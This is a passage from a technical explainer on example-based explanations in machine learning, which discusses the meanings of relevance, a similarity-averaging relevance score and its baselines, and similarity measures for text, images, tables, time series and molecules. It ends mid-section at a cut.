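# Measuring the relevance of example-based explanations by similarity

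## What does it mean for an explanatory example to be relevant?

An example-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's prediction by showing a few of the examples on which the model trained. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of opaque models understandable to people. Better-known techniques in the field include heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered most. The difficulty is choosing relevant examples. Researchers have proposed a simple check, which is to average the examples' similarity to the case being explained. Whether that average measures relevance depends on what "relevant" means.

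Suppose a spam filter flags the text message "You have won a free cruise! Call now to claim." A user wants to know why, and the software shows three messages from the filter's training data, all of which carry the label "spam":

- "You have won a free holiday! Call today to claim."
- "Running late, call me when you're free."
- "Your cabin upgrade is waiting. Call us to confirm."

Each of these messages is arguably relevant, but for a different reason. The holiday message has nearly the same text as the cruise message. The message about running late is plainly not spam, but somebody labelled it as spam, and training on that mistake may have led the model to treat "call" and "free" as signs of spam. The cabin upgrade is a milder advert, and a reader who accepts that it is spam will hardly doubt that the cruise message is too.

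### The basic vocabulary

The flagged message is the explanandum, the thing to be explained. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) use this term in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* and call the method that picks the examples the explainer. For each explanandum, the explainer returns a small set of training examples, each with a score for its importance to the prediction.

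To compare two messages, software usually turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes to represent an input. Inputs that the model treats alike tend to get embeddings that lie close together. Cosine similarity compares two such lists by the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have cosine similarity 1, even though the second is twice as long. Vectors at right angles have cosine similarity 0.

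Many explainers also need the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits a training example. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3. The mislabeled message about running late would probably have a high loss. The gradient of the loss lists how the loss would change with a small change in each of the model's parameters. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient. So if the gradients of two examples point in similar directions, a small training step on one also lowers the loss on the other. Several of the explainers below use this fact.

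### Explanation by similar cases

The oldest example-based explainers come from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program stores past cases, retrieves the ones most similar to a new case, and copies or adapts their answers. Such a program can explain its answer with almost no extra work by showing the retrieved cases, which both resemble the new case and produced the answer. When a neural network makes the prediction instead, the similar cases used to explain it may not have produced it.

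*How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) traces that step to two groups working independently in 1999. Caruana and colleagues used a network to predict deaths from pneumonia. They compared its hidden-layer activations for a new patient with those for every training patient, and offered the closest patient as the explanation. Their paper reported no detailed results or user trials. Shin and Park instead compared the original input features, weighting each by its importance to the network. One way they measured a feature's importance was to set it to zero and calculate how much the network's output changed, on average, across the training set.

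A few years later, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003) tested explanations with people in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*. They built a system that predicted blood-alcohol levels and compared explanations by similar cases with explanations by rules. The cases scored significantly better. Such tests were rare, and Keane and Kenny found fewer than five papers with adequate user testing in the literature they surveyed.

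A nearest-neighbour explainer returns the training examples closest to the case being explained. The designer chooses how to measure closeness. In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) varied the features of that case a little at a time, recorded the black box's predictions, and fitted a linear model to them. They used the model's coefficients to weight the features in the search, which can change which training case is nearest.

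### Explanation by influential examples

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, started from a counterfactual: how would the prediction change if the training set had lacked this example? One could delete the example and train again, but doing so for every example is far too slow. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, replace the deletion with a tiny change in the example's weight and estimate the effect from the trained model alone. Write g(t) for the gradient of the loss at the explanandum, g(z) for the gradient at training example z, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss (the Hessian). The influence of z on t is then

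g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

with the sign chosen so that a positive value marks a helpful example. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives the plain reading: remove an example with positive influence, and the model's confidence in its prediction should drop. The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, which deep networks violate. Koh and Liang nevertheless found the estimates informative for such models.

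Relative influence (RelatIF) corrects this method. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) observed that the most influential examples are often mislabelled or unusual ones with high loss, and that the same few turn up for many different predictions. They therefore looked for the example with the largest effect on a given prediction for a fixed, small change to the model as a whole. One version divides the influence of z by ‖H⁻¹g(z)‖, the size of the parameter shift caused by reweighting z, so that an example no longer ranks highly just because it changes the whole model a lot.

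TracIn follows the training run without changing the training set. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) add up how much the loss on the explanandum falls each time a training step uses example z. If every step uses one example, these amounts, summed over the whole training set, equal the total fall in loss. Tracing every step is impractical, so in practice the method multiplies the loss gradients for z and the explanandum at a few saved checkpoints, weights each product by the step size, and adds them up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that TracIn avoids inverting a matrix but may be less accurate because it uses only selected checkpoints. Some papers, including that of Nematov and colleagues, spell the name "TraceIn".

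*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) tests the counterfactual more directly, by training models on many random subsets of the training data and recording how each one does on the explanandum. It then fits a linear model that predicts this result from which examples the subset contained, and uses the weight on each example as its importance. This takes a great deal of computation. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it involved training 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. The weights describe what a training procedure tends to produce, so they may not fit the one network whose prediction a user is asking about.

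### Three meanings of "relevant"

An example can be relevant because it resembles the case being explained, because it affected the prediction, or because it helps the person who asked for the explanation. The spam messages illustrate these three kinds of relevance in turn.

Koh and Liang show that a training example's resemblance to a test image can differ from its effect on the prediction, using a simple logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. The dot product of two images is a crude measure of their resemblance. The influence formula contains a similar product with two more factors. One grows with the training example's loss and so gives more weight to badly fitted examples. The other, the inverse Hessian, gives more weight to examples that pull the parameters in directions the remaining data constrain only weakly. Pixel values are never negative, so by the dot product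 alone every training 7 appears to support the classification of another 7. But some training 7s made the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7, and Koh and Liang show one of them.

Resemblance and influence often coincide. Ilyas and colleagues found that the largest positive datamodel weights tend to fall on similar images of the same class. Resemblance is therefore a reasonable hint of influence, though one would want to check the influence before basing an explanation on resemblance.

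"Affected the prediction" can reasonably be defined in more than one way. Suppose the training data contain the holiday message twice. Deleting one copy changes almost nothing because the other remains, so a method that estimates the effect of deleting one example gives each copy little credit. Garima and colleagues raise this objection against influence functions. TracIn credits an example whenever training uses it, so both copies get credit. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains more generally that earlier methods define influence through changes to the training set, while TracIn holds the set fixed and tracks how the parameters change during training.

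An example's helpfulness depends on the reader. Bridge and Cummins (2005), in *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, imagine a friend in a bar who wants to convince you that you are over the drink-driving limit. Unless she knows of somebody identical to you, her best precedent is somebody of your sex and weight who ate as little as you, drank less, and was still over the limit. This case lies between yours and the boundary between the two verdicts, and there may well be a closer case that is less persuasive. Bridge and Cummins cite a 2004 experiment by Doyle and colleagues in which an expert preferred the more marginal case to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the case under discussion. One expert is weak evidence, but the reasoning is easy to follow, and it also underlies the cabin upgrade.

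Which examples help also depends on what the person wants to do. Barshan and colleagues argue that high-loss examples make unsatisfying explanations for an end user, but grant that they may be what an engineer needs when debugging a model. For the maintainer of the spam filter, the mislabelled message about running late could be the most useful of the three. The explainer in *Intent-Aware Example-Based Explainability* (Nematov, 2024) adapts to the user's goal. It shows examples that pushed the model towards its prediction to a user who knows that the prediction is right, and adds examples that pushed the other way for a user who is investigating an error. Background knowledge matters too. Nugent and Cunningham warn that a similarity measure can reflect expertise that a novice lacks, so the novice may not see why a retrieved case is relevant.

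### Picking examples and judging them

A second ambiguity in the literature causes more practical confusion. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, use "relevance metric" for the function that ranks the training examples, and the top-ranked example becomes the explanation. Influence functions and cosine similarity are both relevance metrics in this sense, though a plainer name is ranking function. Nematov and colleagues use "relevance" for a grade given to the finished explanation. This grade, the relevance score, is the average similarity between the explanandum and the examples, whatever function picked them.

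The two usages can disagree about the message about running late. If an influence-based explainer ranks it first, it is highly relevant by the ranking function, but it lowers the explanation's relevance score because it hardly resembles the message about the cruise. The two usages can also coincide. If a nearest-neighbour explainer picks examples by cosine similarity and the relevance score uses the same measure, the explainer will always come first among those that return the same number of examples, because it picks the examples that score highest.

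Relevance scores are a form of automatic evaluation. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) adopt a distinction that Doshi-Velez and Kim drew in 2017. In human-grounded evaluation, laypeople or experts judge or use the explanations, as in the blood-alcohol study. In functionality-grounded evaluation, a computer calculates a measure without human input. Automatic evaluation is cheaper and quicker, and it does not depend on which people are sampled. Dembinsky and colleagues still regard human studies as the gold standard for testing whether explanations help people. They add that people are poor judges of technical correctness, because a person who sees a strange explanation cannot tell whether the explainer or the model has failed.

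That last difficulty is why we separate faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the prediction, and plausible if it fits what people expect or find convincing. Writers on case-based reasoning had long drawn a related distinction between showing how a system reached its answer and showing why the answer is good. Dembinsky and colleagues stress that faithfulness and plausibility need not go together. The mislabelled message may be a faithful explanation of the spam filter's decision, though few users would find it plausible. The holiday message is immediately plausible, even if the filter would have flagged the cruise message just as confidently without it.

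In their classification, measures of input similarity count towards plausibility, not faithfulness. These measures compare the explanation with the input without using the model. A relevance score computed on the words of two messages fits that description exactly. A score that uses embeddings from the model being explained fits less well, because the similarity function then reflects some of what the model has learned.

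## How is the relevance score computed?

An explainer's relevance score is the average of its explanations' scores over many explananda. Nematov and colleagues define it as

Rel = 𝔼ₜ [ (1/|E(t)|) Σ sim(t, e) ], where the sum runs over every example e in E(t)

The explanandum is t, E(t) is the set of training examples that the explainer returns for it, and sim(t, e) is the similarity between t and an example e, from 0 to 1. Dividing the sum by |E(t)|, the number of examples in the set, gives the average similarity for one explanation. 𝔼ₜ is the expected value over explananda, which is the average over all the cases that the model might face. Nobody has all of those cases, so researchers estimate the expected value from a sample. If the scores of single explanations have a standard deviation of 0.2, a sample of 100 cases gives a standard error of 0.2/√100 = 0.02. A gap of 0.01 between two explainers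 would then mean little, unless it recurred in most of the cases.

The order of averaging matters when explanations contain different numbers of examples. Suppose an explainer returns one example with similarity 0.9 for one case, and four examples, each with similarity 0.4, for another. The formula gives (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65 because each case counts equally. Pooling all five examples would give 0.50.

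The definition does not specify sim. Nematov and colleagues use the cosine similarity between embeddings, which can in principle be negative. To keep the score between 0 and 1, one can set negative values to 0 or convert each cosine c to (1 + c)/2. The conversion turns 0.50 into 0.75, so a score is hard to interpret unless the paper states the scale.

Cosine similarity also allows a shortcut. If every embedding has length 1, the cosine of two embeddings is just their dot product, and the average over k examples is

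(1/k) Σ t · eᵢ = t · ((1/k) Σ eᵢ)

The expression in brackets on the right is the centroid, or average, of the examples' vectors. Two explanations with the same centroid therefore get the same score, even if their examples are spread around it differently.

### What the average hides

Suppose two explainers each return three examples for the same two text messages:

| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
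|---|---|---|
| Similarities for message 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Similarities for message 2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Average for each message | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.60 and 0.60 |
| Relevance score | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Explainers A and B have equal scores, but a user of A gets a very good explanation for one message and a poor one for the other. The lowest average for a message shows this difference, at 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B.

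Which explainer is better depends on how people use the examples. If a user needs only one good example, A is better, because its best examples average 0.75 and B's average 0.60. If one irrelevant example is enough to put a user off, B is better, because A's worst examples average only 0.50.

Dembinsky and colleagues call the mean the most natural way to combine similarities over many cases, but note that some researchers use the minimum to measure robustness. With thousands of explananda, the minimum depends on a single case, which may be unlike anything in the training data. A histogram of the explanation scores, or the score that 90% of explanations exceed, would be more informative.

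### Labels, signs and weights

Nematov and colleagues represent each example by its features, its label and a number for its importance to the prediction, but the formula uses only the features. If the message about a free holiday had the label "not spam", its similarity to the cruise message would be the same, even though it would then be a poor reason for calling the cruise message spam. The formula doesn't use the model's prediction either. If the model had classified the cruise message as not spam and the explainer had returned the same three examples, the score would not change.

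The formula also treats examples that pushed the model towards its prediction the same as examples that pushed it the other way. An explanation may include opposing examples as a deliberate contrast, so simply leaving them out would be too crude. It seems better to report one score for the examples whose labels match the prediction and another for the rest.

The importance numbers are easier to include. Write w for the absolute value of an example's importance. A weighted score for one explanation is then

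Σ w · sim(t, e) / Σ w

If three examples have similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, their plain average similarity is 0.50 and their weighted average is 0.09 + 0.03 + 0.24 = 0.36. The weighted average is lower because the explainer puts most of the weight on an example that hardly resembles the case. The weights must use the absolute values of the importances, because signed values can put the score far outside the scale. For example, importances of +0.5 and −0.4 with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 would give (0.45 − 0.12)/0.1 = 3.3.

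Weighting may not improve a score. *BERTScore* (2019) describes a metric that compares a machine-written sentence with a reference sentence by matching each word to its most similar counterpart and averaging the similarities. In its experiments, giving rare words more weight sometimes helped a little and sometimes did not help. Weighting a relevance score also lets the explainer, which supplies the weights, raise its score by putting all the weight on the closest example.

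*Comparables XAI* (2026) uses a weighted average of the same form for a different purpose, which is to estimate the value for the new case. It averages the examples' known values, using the similarities as weights.

### The highest possible score

A short proof confirms that, for a fixed number of examples k, no explainer can beat the k nearest neighbours according to sim itself. Take one explanandum and sort the training examples by their similarity to it, so that s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₙ. Now take any explanation with k different examples. Its j-th most similar example has a similarity of at most sⱼ. Otherwise j training examples would have similarities above sⱼ, and the sorted list has room for at most j − 1 of those. Adding up these limits, the explanation's average is at most

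Mₖ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ)/k

and the k nearest neighbours score exactly that. Since this is true for every explanandum, it is true for the average over explananda.

The maximum also cannot rise as k grows. One more neighbour changes it by

Mₖ₊₁ − Mₖ = (sₖ₊₁ − Mₖ)/(k + 1)

The new neighbour is no more similar to the explanandum than any of the first k, so its similarity sₖ₊₁ cannot exceed their average, and adding it either lowers the maximum score or leaves it unchanged. With similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the maximum is 0.90 for one example, 0.85 for two, 0.80 for three and 0.75 for four.

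An explainer that shows one example therefore has an easier task than one that shows ten, so a fair comparison uses the same k for both. The proof covers only the maximum, so an explainer that ranks examples by something other than sim can score higher as k increases. In an image experiment by Nematov and colleagues, relative influence scored 0.74 with two examples, 0.76 with five and 0.68 with ten.

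Researchers can use the maximum to interpret a low score. If every explainer scores low on a case, either they all missed the good examples or the training data contain none, and researchers can find out which with a nearest-neighbour search. In the two-message example, A found three examples for message 1 that average 0.80, and B found three for message 2 that average 0.60. A nearest-neighbour explainer would do at least as well on each message, so it would score at least 0.70 overall, which is more than either A or B scored.

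The proof also means that a high score under a nearest-neighbour explainer's own similarity function is not evidence that the explainer is good. Dembinsky and colleagues raise the general problem, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure may no longer be a reliable test of a method once the method optimises it. One precaution is to compute the score with a different embedding from the one the explainer searches, although both embeddings may miss the same features. A high score also does not show whether the nearest neighbours influenced the prediction.

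### Comparing the score with chance

A score of 0.50 sounds middling, but it may be hardly better than chance. If two random images have an average similarity of 0.45, an explainer that picks its examples at random will score about 0.45. We therefore need a baseline, b, the average similarity of random pairs. A score s can then be rescaled as

(s − b)/(1 − b)

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means that every example is identical to its explanandum, as far as sim can tell.

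The baseline can change one's impression of a result considerably. With two examples per image, Nematov and colleagues report scores of 0.50 for influence functions and 0.74 for relative influence. They give no random-pair baseline, so the values of b below are only for illustration:

| Baseline b | Influence functions | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
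| 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.53 |

Relative influence scores less than twice as high as influence functions if b is 0.20, but nearly six times as high if b is 0.45, where influence functions are close to useless by this measure. The explainers rank in the same order either way, because both scores go through the same formula. Rescaling also removes the ambiguity about negative cosines, because converting every cosine c to (1 + c)/2 halves both s − b and 1 − b, leaving the rescaled score unchanged.

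The formula comes from *BERTScore*, whose raw scores could in theory range from −1 to 1 but in practice fell in a narrow band, which made them hard to read. To find b for each language and embedding model, *BERTScore* averages the raw scores of a million pairs of random sentences from the web. The rescaling is meant only to make the scores easier to read and does not change the rankings.

Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, show that a high raw similarity score can be misleading. They asked five language models questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and compared the answers with people's replies. The models' raw BERTScores were 85.3% to 86.6%, only one to three points above a baseline that compared people's replies to each question with the model's answer to a different question.

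For a relevance score, the simplest baseline is an explainer that picks training examples at random. Its expected score is the average similarity over all pairs of an explanandum and a training example, and it does not depend on k. Other baselines test for more:

- One can draw the random examples only from the class that the model predicted. An explainer has to beat this baseline to show that it does more than find the right class.
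- One can give each explanandum the explanation that belongs to another, much as Krishnappa and colleagues do with answers. An explainer that shows the same three examples for every case scores exactly the same after this shuffle, so its rescaled score is 0, even if those three examples are fairly similar to most cases. Here each explainer has its own baseline, so the ranking can change.

Few cases have an exact match in the training data, so an explainer usually cannot reach a rescaled score of 1. Replacing the 1 in the formula with the nearest-neighbour maximum, Mₖ, gives (s − b)/(Mₖ − b), the share of the possible improvement over chance that the explainer achieves. With b = 0.45 and Mₖ = 0.80, a raw score of 0.74 becomes 0.83.

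None of these formulas accounts for how much the scores vary. A gap of 0.05 over the baseline is large if scores typically vary by 0.02 and small if they vary by 0.20. Krishnappa and colleagues therefore report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, d was about 2 between real and random answers, a very clear separation, but below 0.1 between any two of the five models. They attribute this to the embeddings' design, though three language models acting as judges also separated the five only weakly, so the answers may have been about equally good. Either way, a relevance score that clearly separates an explainer from a random baseline may still be unable to rank two reasonable explainers.

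### Related measures

Research on counterfactual explanations uses an average of the same form. A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that would get a different prediction, such as a loan application with a higher income that the model would approve. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) defines the proximity of k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ to the input x as

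−(1/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x)

The minus sign makes closer examples score higher, so the best possible value is 0. An unchanged copy of the input would score 0 but explain nothing, so the paper also measures validity, the fraction of the k examples that change the prediction. The relevance score is not paired with a similar check. The paper's method generates counterfactuals by minimising a loss that includes their average distance from the input. The paper intentionally evaluates them with somewhat different measures from those in the loss, which partly addresses the concern about Goodhart's law.

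Distances need a baseline, as similarities do. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) divides the distance of each generated counterfactual by a baseline distance for the dataset. For one of its two techniques, the ratio averaged about 1.2, so the counterfactuals were on average about 20% farther from the input than the baseline distance.

Dembinsky and colleagues put proximity in a group of measures called "Minimality", which draws on 25 sources. The measures in their "Input Similarity" group, which draws on 11, check whether a counterfactual resembles real data, so they differ from the relevance score despite the group's name. Some use outlier detectors or estimate how probable the counterfactual is given the training data. Others use distances, such as the "closeness" measure in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), which is the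 average distance from a counterfactual to its k nearest neighbours in the training set. Checking for resemblance to real data would be a strange test for an explanation that consists of training examples, because they are already real data and the nearest neighbour of each one in the training set is itself.

In the review, Input Similarity and Minimality both count towards plausibility, and Minimality also counts towards conciseness. The relevance score is closer to proximity than to anything under Input Similarity. The paper by Nematov and colleagues is not among the 11 sources.

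The "selection relevance score" in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) measures how well a weighted sum of the chosen examples' loss gradients can reconstruct the gradient for the case being explained. Despite the similar name, it is not an average of similarities.

Martin, Liret and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Explainability Methods Intended for Multiple Stakeholders*, compare an explanation with a whole neighbourhood of cases. They worked on a system for a telecoms company, whose office staff have to interpret technical notes by field engineers. A nearest-neighbour classifier recommended an action for each note. To explain the recommendation, the system retrieved sentences from past notes that summarised what the new note shared with its neighbours and how it differed from them. Write x for the new note, c(N) for the centroid of its neighbours, and e for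 the explanation, all as vectors. The two proposed metrics are

Trust-Your-Neighbours = distance between c(N) and e

Meet-In-The-Middle = distance between (x + c(N))/2 and e

Trust-Your-Neighbours assumes that users fail to see what the neighbours have in common, so a good explanation should lie in the middle of them, at their centroid. Meet-In-The-Middle assumes that users need a link between the new note and its neighbours, so a good explanation should lie halfway between the note and the centroid. Both scores can differ from plain similarity to the note. If the note is at 0 on a line and the centroid is at 4, a sentence at 0 is as close to the note as possible, but it is 2 away from the midpoint and 4 away from the centroid.

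Martin and colleagues compared the metrics with engineers' ratings of explanations as useful or not in 23 interactions. Smaller distances were meant to indicate more useful explanations, but explanations very close to the midpoint or the centroid tended not to be useful, and most of the useful ones lay at least some way off. Martin and colleagues suggest that the metrics locate the need for explanation from the model's side and don't account for what the user already understands. They still conclude that similarity is useful for judging explanations, once a better target point is found. That seems optimistic, because the sample is tiny and seven of the eight negative ratings went to explanations of wrong recommendations, so the engineers may have been marking down the recommendation rather than the explanation.

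## Which similarity function suits which kind of data?

The relevance score formula does not specify sim because no single measure of likeness would work for text messages, photographs and molecules. But whoever picks the function also decides what "relevant" means. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a brown cow lying on grass, and an explainer returns a photograph of a brown horse standing in a field. The explanation will score well if sim compares colours and badly if it compares poses or species.

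*Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2020) argues that explanations by similar cases need a meaningful notion of similarity, and that default measures such as Euclidean (straight-line) distance typically fail to provide one. Features differ in importance, and the importance of one may depend on the value of another. But a function that captures all this may be too complicated for users to follow, a problem Nugent and Cunningham also raised for novices.

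For text and images, similarity often means similarity in meaning. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) describes influential examples as non-relevant when they differ in meaning from the case being explained. This criterion is sensible for spam messages but gives little guidance for a row of blood-test results.

### Text

The simplest functions compare words. The Jaccard overlap of two messages is the number of different words they share, divided by the number of different words that appear in either:

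J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Take the message "You have won a free cruise! Call now to claim." and two possible training examples:

- "Are you free now? I have to call a cab."
- "Congratulations! Your prize holiday is waiting. Ring today to collect."

Readers would say that the prize message is closer in meaning to the cruise message than the cab message is, but the cab message has the higher word overlap. Each message has ten distinct words. The cab message shares seven of them with the cruise message, an overlap of 7/13 = 0.54, while the prize message shares only "to", an overlap of 1/19 = 0.05. Leaving out very common words such as "you" and "to" doesn't help, because the cab message still scores 3/7 = 0.43 and the prize message drops to 0.

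The cosine similarity of sentence embeddings should be high for sentences that mean the same thing, even if their words differ. Developers often train encoders, the models that compute embeddings, on pairs of such sentences, so that "ring today to collect" and "call now to claim" get similar embeddings.

Word overlap can sometimes be the better choice. If the spam filter just counts words, overlap may be closer to what drives its predictions, and the cab message would be a revealing example. But a user who wants a precedent for calling the cruise message spam would still want the prize message.

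### Images

Pixel distance compares two images point by point. With brightness values from 0 to 1, the mean squared error is

MSE(x, y) = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and 1 − MSE is a similarity. It goes badly wrong when something moves. Suppose an image consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. If the stripes move sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes from 0 to 1 or back, and the error takes its maximum value of 1. A plain grey image has an error of only 0.25, so by this measure it resembles the stripes better than the shifted stripes do.

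The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images by their average brightness μ, their variance σ² and their covariance σₓᵧ:

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero, and the final score is the average over all windows. SSIM is less sensitive than pixel distance to changes in overall brightness or contrast, but it doesn't solve the problem of the stripes, because the covariance between the original and the shifted version is negative and SSIM is therefore near −1.

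LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a neural network built for image recognition. At several layers, it scales the activations at each position to length 1, takes the squared differences between the two images, and multiplies them by weights fitted to human judgements. It then averages the results within each layer and adds up the averages. Despite its name, LPIPS measures distance, so identical images score 0.

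*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) compares whole images. It concatenates the embeddings from three large vision models, which were fine-tuned on human judgements of which of two images was more similar to a third. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their concatenated embeddings.

DreamSim usually suits a relevance score better than SSIM or LPIPS. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) traces the use of SSIM and LPIPS to image compression, where the task is to detect slight damage to a copy. A training example is a different photograph, so differences between individual pixels hardly matter. However, Fu and colleagues found that DreamSim focuses heavily on foreground objects, so it may underrate an example that shares the background a classifier relied on.

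### Tables, time series and molecules

Tables mix numbers with categories, and the numbers come in different units. Hüllermeier uses the example of 172 mathematics journals, described by features such as yearly citations and impact factor (average citations per recent article). Suppose journal X has 1,000 citations and an impact factor of 0.5, Y has 1,010 and 3.0, and Z has 1,100 and 0.5. The Euclidean distance from X is about 10 for Y and 100 for Z. Y counts as far closer to X, even though its impact factor is six times as high, because citation counts are much larger numbers than impact factors.

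Gower similarity removes the units. For a number, it scores a pair as 1 minus the difference divided by the feature's range in the data. For a category, it gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The similarity is the average over features, with weights if some matter more:

G(x, y) = Σ w_f s_f(x, y) / Σ w_f

If citations range over 5,000 and impact factors over 3, Y now scores 0.58 and Z scores 0.99. But dividing by the range makes the function sensitive to extreme values. A single journal with 500,000 citations would make all the others look almost identical in citations. Dividing by the standard deviation, or replacing values with their ranks, reduces the problem.

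For time series, a point-by-point distance fails in the same way as pixel distance. The series 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0 contain the same spike one step apart, yet they differ at two points out of four. Dynamic time warping lets one series stretch or pause to line up with the other. It fills in a grid from the start of both series with the rule

D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

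where D(i, j) is the lowest total cost of matching the first i points of x with the first j points of y. For the two spikes the cost is 0. That is a good answer if the shape matters, as it might for a spoken word, but a poor one for electricity demand, where a peak at 6 a.m. and a peak at 6 p.m. mean different things. Limiting how far the series can stretch is a common compromise.

Chemists compare molecules by their fingerprints, long lists of 0s and 1s in which a 1 typically records the presence of some chemical fragment. If two fingerprints have a and b ones, of which they share c, their Tanimoto similarity is

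T = c / (a + b − c)

The Tanimoto similarity of two binary molecular fingerprints is the number of ones they share divided by the number of positions where at least one of them has a one. If the fingerprints have 40 and 50 ones and share 30, their similarity is 30/60 = 0.5. This is Jaccard overlap with fragments in place of words, and it too can miss small differences that matter. Two molecules may differ by one small group of atoms and have nearly the same fingerprint, but only one of them binds to the target protein. Chemists call such a pair an activity cliff.

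### Averages need more than the right order

Several of these functions are distances, but a relevance score needs similarities. *Helper Functions*, a companion page to the review by Dembinsky and colleagues from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), recommends converting distances so that higher values always mean more alike. Two possible conversions are 1/(1 + d) and e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance. Both keep pairs in the same order but space them differently, which can change an average.

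Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance show how this happens. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, proves that for vectors of length 1

1 − cos(a, b) = ‖a − b‖² / 2

so both measures put the neighbours of any case in the same order. They can still disagree about explainers. Suppose one explainer returns two examples with cosine similarities of 1.0 and 0.5, and another returns two with 0.8 each. The second has the higher average similarity, 0.80 against 0.75. But the corresponding distances are 0 and 1 for the first explainer and about 0.63 twice for the second, so the first has the lower average distance, 0.50 against 0.63.

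Converting each cosine c to (1 + c)/2 puts it in the range from 0 to 1 and never changes which explainer has the higher average. Setting negative cosines to 0 also puts them in that range, but it can change which average is higher. For example, if one explainer has cosines of −0.4 and 0.6 and another has two cosines of 0.2, the first has the lower average, 0.1 against 0.2. After the negative value is set to 0, the first explainer's average rises to 0.3, which is higher than the second's.

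This matters for learned functions too. *UniSlider* (2026) points out that their training data usually record which of two images is closer to a third, but never by how much. The paper tested whether the distances nevertheless match the amount of change people perceive. It collected 538 judgements of which of two edits had changed an image more, used them to build a scale of perceived change for each of 15 scenes, and correlated each scale with the distances. DreamSim and a newer function, TPIPS, did best and were effectively tied, followed by LPIPS and CLIP (one of the three models in DreamSim). This is encouraging, but the test compared edits of the same picture, and examples in an explanation vary much more.

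For text, Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six encoders with human ratings of sentence pairs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The encoders ordered the pairs about equally well, but the same cosine meant very different things. Three of them illustrate the range:

| Encoder | Rank correlation with people | Average human rating at a cosine near 0.8 | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 |
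|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.81 | 0.70 to 0.76 | 17.5% |
| bge-base | 0.86 | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| gte-base | 0.85 | 0.19 to 0.21 | 84.5% |

A relevance score of 0.8 could mean that people find the examples very similar or that they find them barely related. People rated 24.5% of the pairs 0.8 or higher.

Tacheny's remedy is to fit an increasing curve for each encoder that converts its cosine into the expected human rating. The simplest version is

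g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

where a and b come from pairs that people have rated. On new pairs from the same benchmark, the average gap between score and human rating for the worst encoders fell from about 0.36 to about 0.02. The curves did not carry over to two other datasets, whose raters had followed different instructions. For some encoders the fitted curve was even worse there than the raw cosine: all-mpnet's gap on one dataset rose from 0.04 to 0.11. The encoders still agreed better with one another after the conversion, so it helps when comparing scores across papers, even if the numbers no longer match what people would say.

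### Crowded embeddings

Some encoders produce high cosine similarities for every pair of inputs because their embeddings all lie in a narrow cone, where the angle between any two is small.

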